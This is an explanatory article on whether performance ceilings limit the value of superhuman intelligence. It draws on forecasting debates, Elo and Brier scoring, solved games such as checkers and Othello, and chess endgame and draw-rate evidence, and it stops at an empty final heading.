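# Performance ceilings and near-optimal play as limits on the value of greater intelligence

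## The argument from performance ceilings and how room for improvement is measured

A performance ceiling is the best result that any player or method could achieve on a task, given the rules and the information available. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two players who make no mistakes always draw. Most people can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon, and someone who has done so will at least draw against any opponent, however intelligent. A task's headroom is the gap between present human performance and the ceiling, which in tic-tac-toe is zero.

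The idea matters in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). People who expect a superhuman AI to become very powerful often assume that it would outperform humans by a wide margin at almost everything, from invention to persuasion. Critics of that assumption point to ceilings. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many tasks that matter have a ceiling.
2. Skilled people already perform close to it.
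3. Greater intelligence therefore buys little on those tasks, and a superhuman AI would gain less over people than many expect.

Few people dispute the first premise, since any task with a best possible score has a ceiling. The disagreement is over the second premise, an empirical claim, which researchers can check only one task at a time. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a small gap in performance is worth little.

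### Which tasks have little headroom

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) gave two opposite reasons why a task may leave little room for improvement. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well, in which case it has a "low ceiling". They considered an intelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics, because any limit on it would also apply to weaker systems. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore predict the future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson answered that nothing physical can measure the present exactly, and that in chaotic systems such as the weather, even the smallest error grows until it makes the forecast useless.

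Near-perfect human results show that an easy task leaves little room for improvement, but on an impossible task people fail often, and frequent failure looks like room for improvement. For example, people guess the toss of a fair coin correctly half the time, and the human error rate alone would not reveal that no other guesser can do better. Showing this requires a proof or a good model of the task. Heninger and Johnson offer such proofs only for some tasks and accept that many others have ample headroom.

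*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists weak points in the argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. One is that an AI can vastly surpass people at a task only if the task leaves enough room above human performance.

| Headroom | Kind of task | Examples from Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Little | People know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it | Tic-tac-toe; solving a Rubik's cube reliably |
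| Little | People already obtain most of the value | The design of forks |
| Little | Better performance quickly becomes intractable | Problems with known computational limits; long-range weather forecasts |
| Much | The value of a performance depends on beating an opponent | Prosecution and defence in court |
| Much | Twice as fast is twice as good, and thinking time sets the speed | Sciences in which thought is the main bottleneck |
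| Much | Theory suggests that the best performance lies far beyond any yet seen | Possibly chess |
| Much | People use very inefficient methods | Arithmetic before calculators |

The fork example shows that how fast machines can improve something is different from how much it can be improved. Machines might improve forks more than twice as fast as human designers do, but if forks are already 95% as good as they can be, no machine will make one that is twice as good. As the last row of the table suggests, one can argue for headroom without knowing where the ceiling is by finding something crude in the human method. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that a calculator would beat them. Grace suspects that much human thought is similarly makeshift, and reports that she reasons about macroeconomics with her intuitions about water. She guesses that the domains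 that will matter have a lot of headroom, though she does not find this obvious.

The AI researcher François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, made a more sweeping version of the argument in March 2026, in remarks quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly spherical, further work changes very little. He granted that individual people are not quite at the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thought people could get most of these advantages from external tools.

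Chollet offered an analogy and no measurement, so his remark restates the second premise without supporting it. A year earlier, Smith had similarly suggested that people may be close to the theoretical maximum in a few narrow abilities, such as drawing patterns from sparse data. That would explain why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but only sensible about where to have lunch. Smith has since described how Chollet could be wrong. A group of people can pool only what its members can grasp and explain to one another, and some regularities may be too diffuse for that. Smith gives the example of human language, which language models produce fluently even though decades of research found few simple laws behind it. If much of nature and society is like language, groups of people with notebooks and computers will not match a machine that can use such patterns directly.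 Smith adds that birth rates limit the number of human minds, whereas anyone with enough money can run more copies of an AI, so the quantity of thought could keep growing even if its quality were capped.

### The dispute over forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned the argument into a prediction in their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology. They think human limitations are large enough for AI to far exceed human performance in only a few real cognitive tasks, such as chess. In many others they see a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance in the events themselves, and they think people are already near that limit. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading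 people to act against their own self-interest.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for a World Bank conference, lists three limits on human ability, with an example of each: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and limits of knowledge (medical research). Under this division, extra computing power directly removes only the first. A medical researcher who thinks faster still needs a trial to find out whether a drug works.

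The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very rapidly, replied to this argument in 2025. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some domains have irreducible error but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". The group compares putting the limit at the current human record to learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and taking that for the speed of light. Human talent has a long tail, so the best person in a city of a million surpasses the best in a village of a hundred, and someone elsewhere in the world surpasses both. Better tools then raise the record further. In forecasting, an observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the limit. By 2010 the limit would have seemed to be superforecasters, individuals with a proven record among the most accurate in tournaments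 on world events, and by 2020 it would have seemed to be teams of them. Evolution also did not select humans for accuracy in forecasting contests.

The history is good evidence that people underestimate ceilings. It is weaker evidence about how much headroom remains, because performance can keep improving as it approaches a limit. Similarly, the point about evolution gives a reason to doubt that people are exactly at the ceiling, but Narayanan and Kapoor claimed only that people are near it. The AI Futures Project conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example, and that it is more plausibly near a theoretical maximum than, say, energy generation is.

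Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology after the essay. They wrote that they had never meant irreducible error to be a fixed number, since better polling lowers it, as does training that helps forecasters use the polls. They also counted people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability rather than defining it biologically. Progress in AI can therefore improve human performance as well as AI performance. They still claimed that, because of how the task is structured, huge amounts of computation do not help in forecasting as they do in chess, and that trained teams with fairly simple tools can come close to the best achievable accuracy.

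This answer clarifies the claim but makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the newest AI and knows when to defer to it, the team need never do worse than the AI alone, so the prediction is nearly true by definition. The original wording, which refers to "simple automated tools", is stricter and easier to prove wrong. Grace noticed the same shifting comparison in 2022, when she wrote that an AI that made pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who had an image generator.

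The two sides have since agreed on much without settling this point. On 12 November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to match or exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but they "disagree on the upper bound of capabilities" and do not discuss the prediction about forecasting and persuasion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* (2026), Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's reply, gave about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. Daniel Reeves, who had co-written a 2010 study of prediction markets, objected in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) that Alexander was too ready to extrapolate recent progress. Reeves also thought that Narayanan and Kapoor would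 deserve less credit than Alexander offered them, even if forecasting turned out to have irreducible error. Test results so far fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than a lead for AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), which treats the superforecasters' median as a reference point, not a ceiling.

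### Elo ratings and Brier scores

In games, the usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. The difference between two ratings predicts the average score between the players, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.50. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76, 400 gives 0.91 and 800 gives 0.99. Different mixes of wins, draws and losses can produce the same expected score. A player who scores 0.64 may win 64 games in a hundred and lose 36, or win 28 and draw 72.

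The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no prediction, so a rating by itself doesn't measure how far a player is from perfect play. Locating the ceiling requires an estimate of how a player would score against a perfect opponent. If the player's average score would be s, the perfect opponent's rating is 400 × log₁₀((1 − s)/s) points higher. Someone who drew one game in five and lost the rest would score 0.1 and be rated about 382 points below the perfect opponent. Someone who always drew, as a competent tic-tac-toe player does, would have the same rating as the perfect opponent. The formula gives no finite answer for a player who lost every game, so draws against very strong opponents are valuable evidence about where a ceiling lies.

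Forecasters use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it the probability f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), is the irreducible error. It does not depend on the forecast, so no forecaster can lower it. The second term is the penalty for being wrong about the chance, and it is zero when f equals p. If the true chance is 0.3, the best expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.4 scores 0.22 on average, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

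A forecaster who is ten percentage points off thus adds only 0.01 to an irreducible loss of 0.21. It would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for the expected gap between the perfect forecaster and the one who says 0.4 to reach twice its standard error. On a short test, luck can easily make two forecasters look equal even if only one is at the ceiling.

The "true chance" in the formula depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose a new poll divides the events with a chance of 0.3 into two equal groups, one with a chance of 0.1 and the other 0.5. The best expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25, so the ceiling has moved without anyone becoming more intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that irreducible error is not a constant, and anyone estimating headroom has to state which information they take as given. An AI that finds relevant information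 others have overlooked may score better than a ceiling calculated without it.

Scores also depend on the questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so one can only judge forecasters against each other. The room for skill also varies widely by subject. By his figures, prediction markets on sport beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website with mostly geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13. Leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, which makes results hard to predict, while many political questions have a fairly predictable answer.

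### Closeness, value and competition

The word "ceiling" can blur three questions: how close people are to the best result, what the remaining gap is worth, and whether rivals compete over it. Forks are close to their ceiling, and the rest of the gap is worth little to anyone. A one percent fuel saving is just as small a gap, but an airline would pay a great deal for it because the saving recurs on every flight.

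Alexander tried in 2026 to estimate the size of such a gap in forecasting. He used a scale on which the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then asked where AI would top out if it improved on the best people by as much as some earlier advance had improved on what came before. The step from simple statistical models to prediction markets gave a score of 56, the step from ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, gave 65, and the lead of chess programs over human champions gave 85. If a prediction market put the chance of an event at 50% and the event later happened, AIs at those three levels would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. Astral Codex Ten presents these gains of 4 to 12 percentage points as worth having, since people who consult a market usually know the rough answer already and want to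 learn whether the chance is nearer 55% or 75%. Estimates like these shift the dispute from whether a limit exists to how large it is. The figures rest on analogies and rough conversions between scales, and Alexander says that the true amount could be quite different.

In competition, a tiny gap in skill can be decisive. Alexander notes that if the best people played chess 99% as well as possible and machines played 99.9% as well, the machines might still win every game. Grace hesitated over such contests because an AI could probably beat people in them. But she reasoned that it could not get more out of them than people ever did, since one side's gain is the other's loss. If brilliant virtual prosecutors face brilliant virtual defence lawyers, the outcomes in court stay the same. If only one side has the better lawyer, the total at stake is unchanged, but that side gets more of it.

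The opponent also affects how much there is to gain. Against a perfect tic-tac-toe player, no one can do better than draw. Against a beginner, a player who sets traps wins more often than one who plays safe, and one who can also predict beginners' mistakes wins more often still. Outside board games, the stronger party may also be free to avoid contests that end in a draw.

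## Checkers, Othello and chess endgames: human champions against proven perfect play

Measuring how far a champion is from the ceiling requires knowing what perfect play would achieve, and for most tasks nobody knows. But researchers have solved a few board games, meaning they have established by computation or proof how the game ends if neither side makes a mistake. In these games, they can compare a champion's results, and sometimes individual moves, with perfect play.

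### How a game is solved

In a two-player game with no chance or hidden information, such as chess or checkers, every position is a win, a loss or a draw for the player to move, assuming best play by both sides. Researchers determine which it is by working forward from the start of the game and backward from the end.

A program can solve endgames by working backwards from finished positions, whose results follow from the rules. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. The program can apply this rule repeatedly to reach positions many moves from the end. In checkers, it starts with one piece on the board, then moves on to two, then three. This produces an endgame tablebase, a database that gives the exact result of every position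 with few pieces left.

A forward search starts from the opening position and tries moves and replies. Trying all of them would take far too long, but a proof doesn't require trying them all. To show that a player can always draw, a program must deal with every reply the opponent could make, but it has to find only one adequate move at each of the player's own turns. Once it has found a move that guarantees the result, it can skip the alternatives (Computational Complexity blog, 2023), which is the idea behind alpha-beta pruning. If every position offers 8 moves, there are about 10¹⁸ sequences of 20 moves, but in the best case the program examines only about 10⁹, the square root of that number.

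Researchers distinguish several levels of solution. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, added the last one in this table to three existing ones:

| Level | What researchers know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of perfect play from the start, but no strategy for reaching it | Hex on large boards |
| Weak | The result, and a strategy that achieves it from the start | Checkers, Othello |
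| Strong | The result from every position | Awari; chess endgames with few pieces |
| Ultra-strong | The result from every position, and how to improve on it against an opponent who makes mistakes | Nine men's morris |

A weak solution establishes the best result possible against a perfect opponent. It may not cover positions that arise only after a mistake, so a program that follows it will never lose but may fail to win when the opponent blunders.

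### The proof that checkers is a draw

Checkers, or draughts on an 8 × 8 board, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They started in 1989, gave up for some years because the problem was too hard, and resumed in 2001 with much faster computers. Their tablebase gave the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Because checkers players must capture whenever they can, pieces disappear quickly, and the search forward from the start of the game soon reached positions in the tablebase.

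The forward search relied on estimates from Chinook, the group's checkers-playing program. At first it counted any position with a large enough estimated advantage as a win. After outlining a proof on that assumption, it raised the threshold and repeated the work until the proof no longer depended on estimates. Tournament games begin with one of roughly 300 three-move openings, chosen at random, but 19 of them were enough to settle the value of the game. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, less than a millionth of the total.

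The result surprised few experts, since grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers was a draw. The group used a line of play from the human literature to guide the start of the search. When they compared the proof's main lines with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the analysis. Strong players had collectively come close to the truth about the positions they studied most. They were less reliable elsewhere. Schaeffer and Lake report that computer checks of Chinook's library of 60,000 opening positions led to hundreds of corrections to the literature.

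### Marion Tinsley and Chinook

No one is a better example of a human near the ceiling than Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who dominated checkers from the 1950s to the 1990s. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counted seven losses in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life, two of them to Chinook, across thousands of games, including casual ones. *Checkers Is Solved* gives only three losses between 1950 and 1991, while *How Checkers Was Solved*, a magazine article about the project, gives five between 1950 and 1990.

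An exhibition match in 1990 showed how deeply Tinsley understood checkers. When Chinook made its tenth move in one game, he immediately said, "You're going to regret that." The program's search rated its own position as slightly better, but it went on to lose. Schaeffer and Lake later proved with a larger tablebase that the move had lost the game and that another would have drawn. According to Schaeffer, a program would have had to search about sixty moves ahead to find this.

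Tinsley and Chinook played for a man-machine world title in London in 1992. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. One of his wins came when a malfunction forced Chinook's team to resign. His score of 20.5 out of 39 corresponds to a lead of about 18 Elo points, so the two were almost equal. In the 1994 rematch, they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. He died the following year, without having lost a match to the program.

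Analysis of the London games found mistakes by Tinsley that the results alone would not reveal. In the seventh game, which was drawn, he overlooked a winning move. Schaeffer recalled in *Man Versus Machine* that Tinsley first insisted the move would only have drawn, then conceded the next morning that it won. Tinsley lost the eighth game and wrongly blamed his tenth move, which he called a "real boner", according to The Spectator (1992). Schaeffer (1997) reported in *Programmed by God* that a deep analysis by Chinook in 1995 had found no real trouble after that move, and that the fatal mistake came four moves later.

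These examples do not give an error rate for Tinsley's career, because counting all his mistakes would require the value of every position he reached, which a weak solution does not provide. But he lost a larger share of his games to Chinook than to people. By Schaeffer's count, he lost five games to people in 45 years, at most about one in 400. He lost two of 39 to Chinook in London, about one in 20. He was 65 by then, but Schaeffer reported that knowledgeable players considered him as good in his last years as in 1950 or 1970. A more likely explanation than age is that Chinook took risks, whereas most human opponents had played for a draw against him.

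The 1992 match shows only that Chinook, a somewhat different opponent of about Tinsley's strength, could beat him much more often than people did. It did not measure how far Tinsley was from perfect play, because Chinook was not perfect then either. Years later, Schaeffer called Tinsley "only almost perfect".

### Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over the opponent's discs that lie in a line between two of their own. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. The game has about 10²⁸ possible positions, tens of millions of times as many as checkers. Takizawa (2023) showed in *Othello is Solved* that Othello, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play, as human experts had predicted.

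Takizawa listed all positions that can arise with 50 squares still empty, about three million ignoring mirror images, and used an existing Othello program, Edax, to estimate the result of each. He then selected 2,587 positions that would together prove the game is a draw if the estimates were right. To verify those estimates, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, using a modified Edax that searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions on a supercomputer. This is a weak solution, and Takizawa does not guarantee that his program will exploit an opponent's blunder. He suggested that chess might be the next great game to be solved, but thought this might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as more computing power. No larger popular board game appears to have been solved since.

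There is less evidence about the errors of Othello champions than about Tinsley's, but in 1997 the program Logistello played six games against the reigning world champion, Takeshi Murakami, and won them all. Othello is a draw under perfect play, so Murakami must have made at least one losing mistake in every game. Checkers is also a draw under perfect play, but Tinsley came much closer to playing perfectly than Murakami did. Because Murakami lost every game, the match can't be used to estimate the gap between him and Logistello in Elo points.

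Small differences in accuracy add up in Othello because each player makes about 30 moves. An experienced player quoted by Econlib (2011) thought he would be lucky to win 5 games out of 100 against the world champion, even though the difference in their accuracy per move seemed small. If mistakes are independent, someone who chooses the right move 99% of the time plays all 30 moves without a mistake in 74% of games, compared with 21% for someone who is right 95% of the time.

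Champions today may be more accurate because they memorise long lines that a computer has checked. In *The Catch-22 Perfect Storm*, Plowman (2025) questioned whether a first-round game between two leading players at the 2025 world championships had involved any spontaneous decisions. If players rely on memorised lines, a game without errors shows how well they remember and is little evidence of how well they would find the moves themselves. Such preparation also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point that tools can raise human performance.

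### Human errors in chess endgames

Nobody has solved chess, but tablebases give perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, so researchers can check human moves there in bulk. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces. They drew positions from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They excluded positions that were already lost, since no move could make those worse, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

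They defined a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They measured the difficulty of a position by its "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 18 are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.9, and someone choosing moves at random would blunder 90% of the time.

A simple model roughly fitted the data. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. If β is the blunder potential, then

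blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. The formula then gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

Even a 1% blunder rate adds up over many decisions. If errors were independent, a top player facing 20 positions with a blunder potential of 0.5 would have about an 18% chance of blundering at least once, and an amateur would have about a 73% chance.

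Blunders became less frequent as ratings rose, although the curve flattened among the highest-rated players in each group. A position's blunder potential affected the blunder rate more than the player's rating did. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential outweighed a 600-point rating advantage. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so this comparison is approximate.

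Anderson and colleagues found that in amateur games where each side had three minutes for all its moves, blunders rose steeply when a player had less than about ten seconds left, but having more time than that made little difference. Extra time helped stronger players more than weaker ones. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, probably because they stopped to think when they did not know what to do. In a few common positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones.

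The study shows that an average can hide where players could improve. A grandmaster may play perfectly in most simple endgames and still fail regularly in the few where nearly every move is wrong. The data also come from real games, in which players often resign or agree to a draw once the result is clear, so the positions they play out may be harder than a random selection.

### Endings that experts misjudged

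Chess players used to regard the ending of queen against rook as a fairly routine win for the queen. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a tablebase for it, and the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the computer's defence within 50 moves, the limit after which a player could claim a draw. Perfect play would have won from the starting position in 31 moves, but Browne failed. He then studied the ending, tried again from another position that was also a win in 31, and captured the rook on the 50th move. Much of his disadvantage therefore came from a lack of knowledge that he could acquire, but even after studying he needed 19 more moves than perfect play.

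In another ending, experts were wrong about the result itself. For more than a century, textbooks taught that a knight could draw against two bishops by reaching a particular defensive set-up. In 1983, Thompson's tablebase showed that the bishops usually win, although they can need as many as 66 moves. Some of these wins become draws under the usual 50-move limit, so the ceiling depends on the rules as well as the pieces.

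Checkers has similar cases. An article from 1800 argued that White would win a certain position with correct play, and other players disagreed. Chinook settled the dispute almost two centuries later, according to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*. In a world championship game against Walter Hellman, Willie Ryan had two moves that would have drawn and played neither. The Checker Maven's *Did Willie Ryan Make A Blunder That Cost Him The World Championship?* reports that the players' published analysis apparently missed both too.

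Computers without a complete tablebase can also be wrong. The Checker Maven's *The Legendary Tinsley* presented a position from Tinsley's title match with Hellman as a win for Tinsley, and an initial computer analysis supported this. After a reader questioned the result, a deeper search with a ten-piece tablebase showed the position was a draw. Hellman had lost because of a later mistake that neither the first analysis nor generations of experts had identified as decisive.

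### Small games and unpunished mistakes

The solved games are not a representative sample of difficult tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that every game solved before checkers had relatively few positions, moves that were relatively easy to choose, or both. A game with many positions can still be easy to solve. Schaeffer and Lake give the example of a game in which players take turns placing stones on a Go board with 361 points, and the first to place 181 wins. It has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, but anyone can see who will win.

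The features that make a game solvable probably also help people play it well, so Tinsley's near-perfection is weak evidence about tasks with more possibilities, hidden information or changing rules. Mistakes in solved games are more informative. If grandmasters still blunder with six pieces on the board, they are unlikely to play perfectly with 32, although a full board may offer more moves that preserve the result. Chess has an estimated 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ positions, so any estimate of its ceiling must rest on evidence other than a full solution.

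A record of draws can also hide many mistakes, because a mistake affects the result only if the opponent exploits it. Suppose a champion makes one losing mistake in every five games, and human opponents exploit one in 20 of these mistakes. If all the other games are drawn, the champion loses one game in 100. Someone who assumed those opponents played perfectly would put the champion about 3 Elo points below the ceiling. A perfect opponent would exploit every mistake and win 20 games in 100, which corresponds to a gap of about 70 points.

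The gap would be even wider against an opponent that chose moves likely to cause mistakes. At the 1990 US championship, Chinook's search had found by the tenth move that eight of its 32 games were draws with correct play. Schaeffer reported in *Checkers* that the program still won two of them because its human opponents could not see as far ahead and made mistakes. The Chinook team later changed the program to prefer draws that were harder for the other side. In a 1994 test match against the grandmaster Derek Oldbury, it won three games, all of which it had already announced as draws.

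Programs for other games have exploited the same weakness. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program for nine men's morris, which is also a draw with perfect play. The program steers towards drawn positions in which the opponent will have trouble finding the right moves. In the standard version of the game, once the program reached a favourable type of drawn position, its opponent almost always made a mistake and lost.

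## Chess: draws at the top and the estimated rating of perfect play

Nobody has solved chess, so estimates of its ceiling rely on indirect evidence. The strongest players draw most of their games against each other, as one would expect if a game without mistakes ends in a draw. Enthusiasts have also extrapolated various trends in playing strength to estimate a perfect player's rating, with results ranging from about 3,700 to more than 10,000.

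### How often strong players draw

In classical chess, where a game can last several hours, stronger players draw more often. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a February 2026 analysis of ten years of classical games, found that players rated 2600 drew about 60% of their games against each other and players rated 2750 drew about 67%. Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026) puts the draw rate for elite grandmasters above 70%. Draws are much rarer when players of all levels are included. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), which covers 3.9 million classical games, reports a draw rate of about 24% from 2015 to early 2020 and about 28% after the Covid interruption.

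World championship matches vary more. All 12 classical games of the 2018 match were draws, while the 2024 match had five decisive games out of 14. In the current match, Javokhir Sindarov had won two of the first ten games against Gukesh Dommaraju and drawn the other eight, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 10* (2026).

Human draws reflect players' choices as well as accurate play. Players can agree to a draw or repeat moves to force one, and many prefer a safe half point to a risky attempt to win. Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, puts the usual elite draw rate at 65–75% but found that it was noticeably lower in games from March 2026. He attributes this partly to the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title, because a win there is worth much more than a draw. Engine-based preparation also contributes to draws, since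 players who have memorised sound opening moves have fewer chances to go wrong.

In correspondence chess, players may take weeks over a move and consult engines. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between the top-rated players end in draws. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins in the final of the 33rd world championship, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. All ten wins resulted from the death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, and ten people shared the title.

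Engines draw nearly as often when they start from the normal position. Uski's *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2* describes 100-game matches between Stockfish 17.1, a 2025 version of the strongest engine, and a development version of the same program. They drew 98% of the games with one minute each plus 0.6 seconds a move, and all of them with twice as much time. Two versions of one program probably misjudge many of the same positions, which would inflate the draw rate. A 2019 match between unrelated engines had fewer draws. According to My TCEC Experience's *S14 bonus match, Leela* (2019), Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself, beat Stockfish by 16 wins to 4, with 80 draws.

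Draws are much less common when organisers make engines start from unbalanced openings. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game final. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in each of the two finals that Stockfish won in 2019, 43 in the September 2025 final and 36 in the April 2026 final. The decline more likely reflects more lopsided openings than weaker engines, since Chessdom describes each season's Stockfish as clearly stronger than the last.

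### Why organisers impose unbalanced openings

The main reason is that organisers need decisive games to tell engines apart. Another reason is variety. In the 2019 match from the normal starting position, 30 of Leela's 50 games as White began with the same 15 half-moves (a half-move is a move by one side).

Engines evaluate positions in units of a pawn. Modern engines are calibrated so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, according to a contributor to *I wonder if chess is a draw with less ranks*, a discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess. Qi reports that Stockfish gives White between +0.22 and +0.25 at the start, which is usually too little to win. Organisers therefore look for openings close to +1.00, where a small difference in skill can decide between a win and a draw. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (2025) discusses 25,000 pairs of games from openings that Stockfish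 had evaluated at +0.90 to +1.19. About 45% of the games were still draws.

To keep the contest fair, the engines play each opening twice, swapping sides. If the favoured side wins both games, the wins cancel out, as happened in games 97 and 98 of the 2025 final, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). An engine usually gains on its opponent by winning with the favoured side and drawing with the other.

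### How draws compress ratings

Suppose one player wins 8% of the games against another, loses 2% and draws 90%. The stronger player scores 53%, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of about 21 points. With the same four-to-one ratio of wins to losses but no draws, the score would be 80% and the lead about 241 points.

In the next table, the ratio of wins to losses stays at four to one and only the share of draws changes. The last column shows roughly how many games it takes for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

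| Draws | Stronger player's score | Elo lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 241 | 7 |
| 50% | 65% | 108 | 18 |
| 80% | 56% | 42 | 52 |
| 90% | 53% | 21 | 107 |
| 98% | 50.6% | 4 | 550 |

Leela's result against Stockfish in 2019 matches the row for 80% draws exactly. Intermittent Conjecture's *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) describes a more extreme hypothetical match in which one side wins 12 games, loses none and draws 123,765. The Elo gap would be about 0.03 points, even if the winner played perfectly and the loser did not.

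This compression caused practical trouble in correspondence chess, where the ratings of leading players hardly moved. The game's international federation asked Glickman for a new system and adopted it in 2023. In his model, each player has a strength θ. Leaving aside the advantage of the white pieces,

wins / losses = exp(θ₁ − θ₂).

For two players of equal strength θ, the ratio of draws to wins by either player is exp(β₀ + β₁θ), where β₀ and β₁ are constants estimated from past games. If β₁ is positive, equally matched players draw more often the stronger they are. A four-to-one ratio of wins to losses implies the same difference in strength whether the players draw half their games or nearly all of them.

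Some engine testers leave out draws when they calculate ratings. In the thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* (2021), Ed Schröder recalculated one rating list without them. Stockfish 13, with 1,157 wins and 46 losses, was rated 4,098. A different way of counting results can therefore raise an engine's rating above 4,000 even if it plays the same moves.

Both methods are valid. The ordinary Elo gap predicts how many points a player will score, which is what matters in a tournament. The ratio of wins to losses shows more clearly which player is better at creating and exploiting mistakes. If the Elo gap between an engine and a perfect player were small, the engine would score nearly as many points as the perfect player in games between them, but it could still be much worse at creating and exploiting mistakes.

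### Human and engine ratings

The highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Engine ratings vary between lists. Quisinsky, in *Max. possible Elo with an balanced book, error-bar ... some logical things!*, put Stockfish 18, released in 2026, at 3,575 on his own scale. In the thread *Chess is a Draw* (2024), Uri Blass noted that the top engine was rated above 3,800 on one list from the testing group CCRL and below 3,650 on another, based on slower games.

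Quisinsky's figure is 693 points above Carlsen's record rating, so the formula would predict a score of about 2% for Carlsen. This calculation treats two separate pools of players as one. Elo ratings are meaningful only within a group whose members are linked by games, directly or through common opponents, and top grandmasters rarely play serious matches against engines. Engine lists also appear to be stretched compared with human ratings, so a 100-point gap may not mean the same thing in both. Bugs in weaker engines can distort a list too. Blass noted that the gaps between ratings shrink if many engines alternate between good games and stupid blunders. Intermittent Conjecture concluded only that Stockfish would beat Carlsen between 90% and 100% of the time.

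### Estimates of the perfect player's rating

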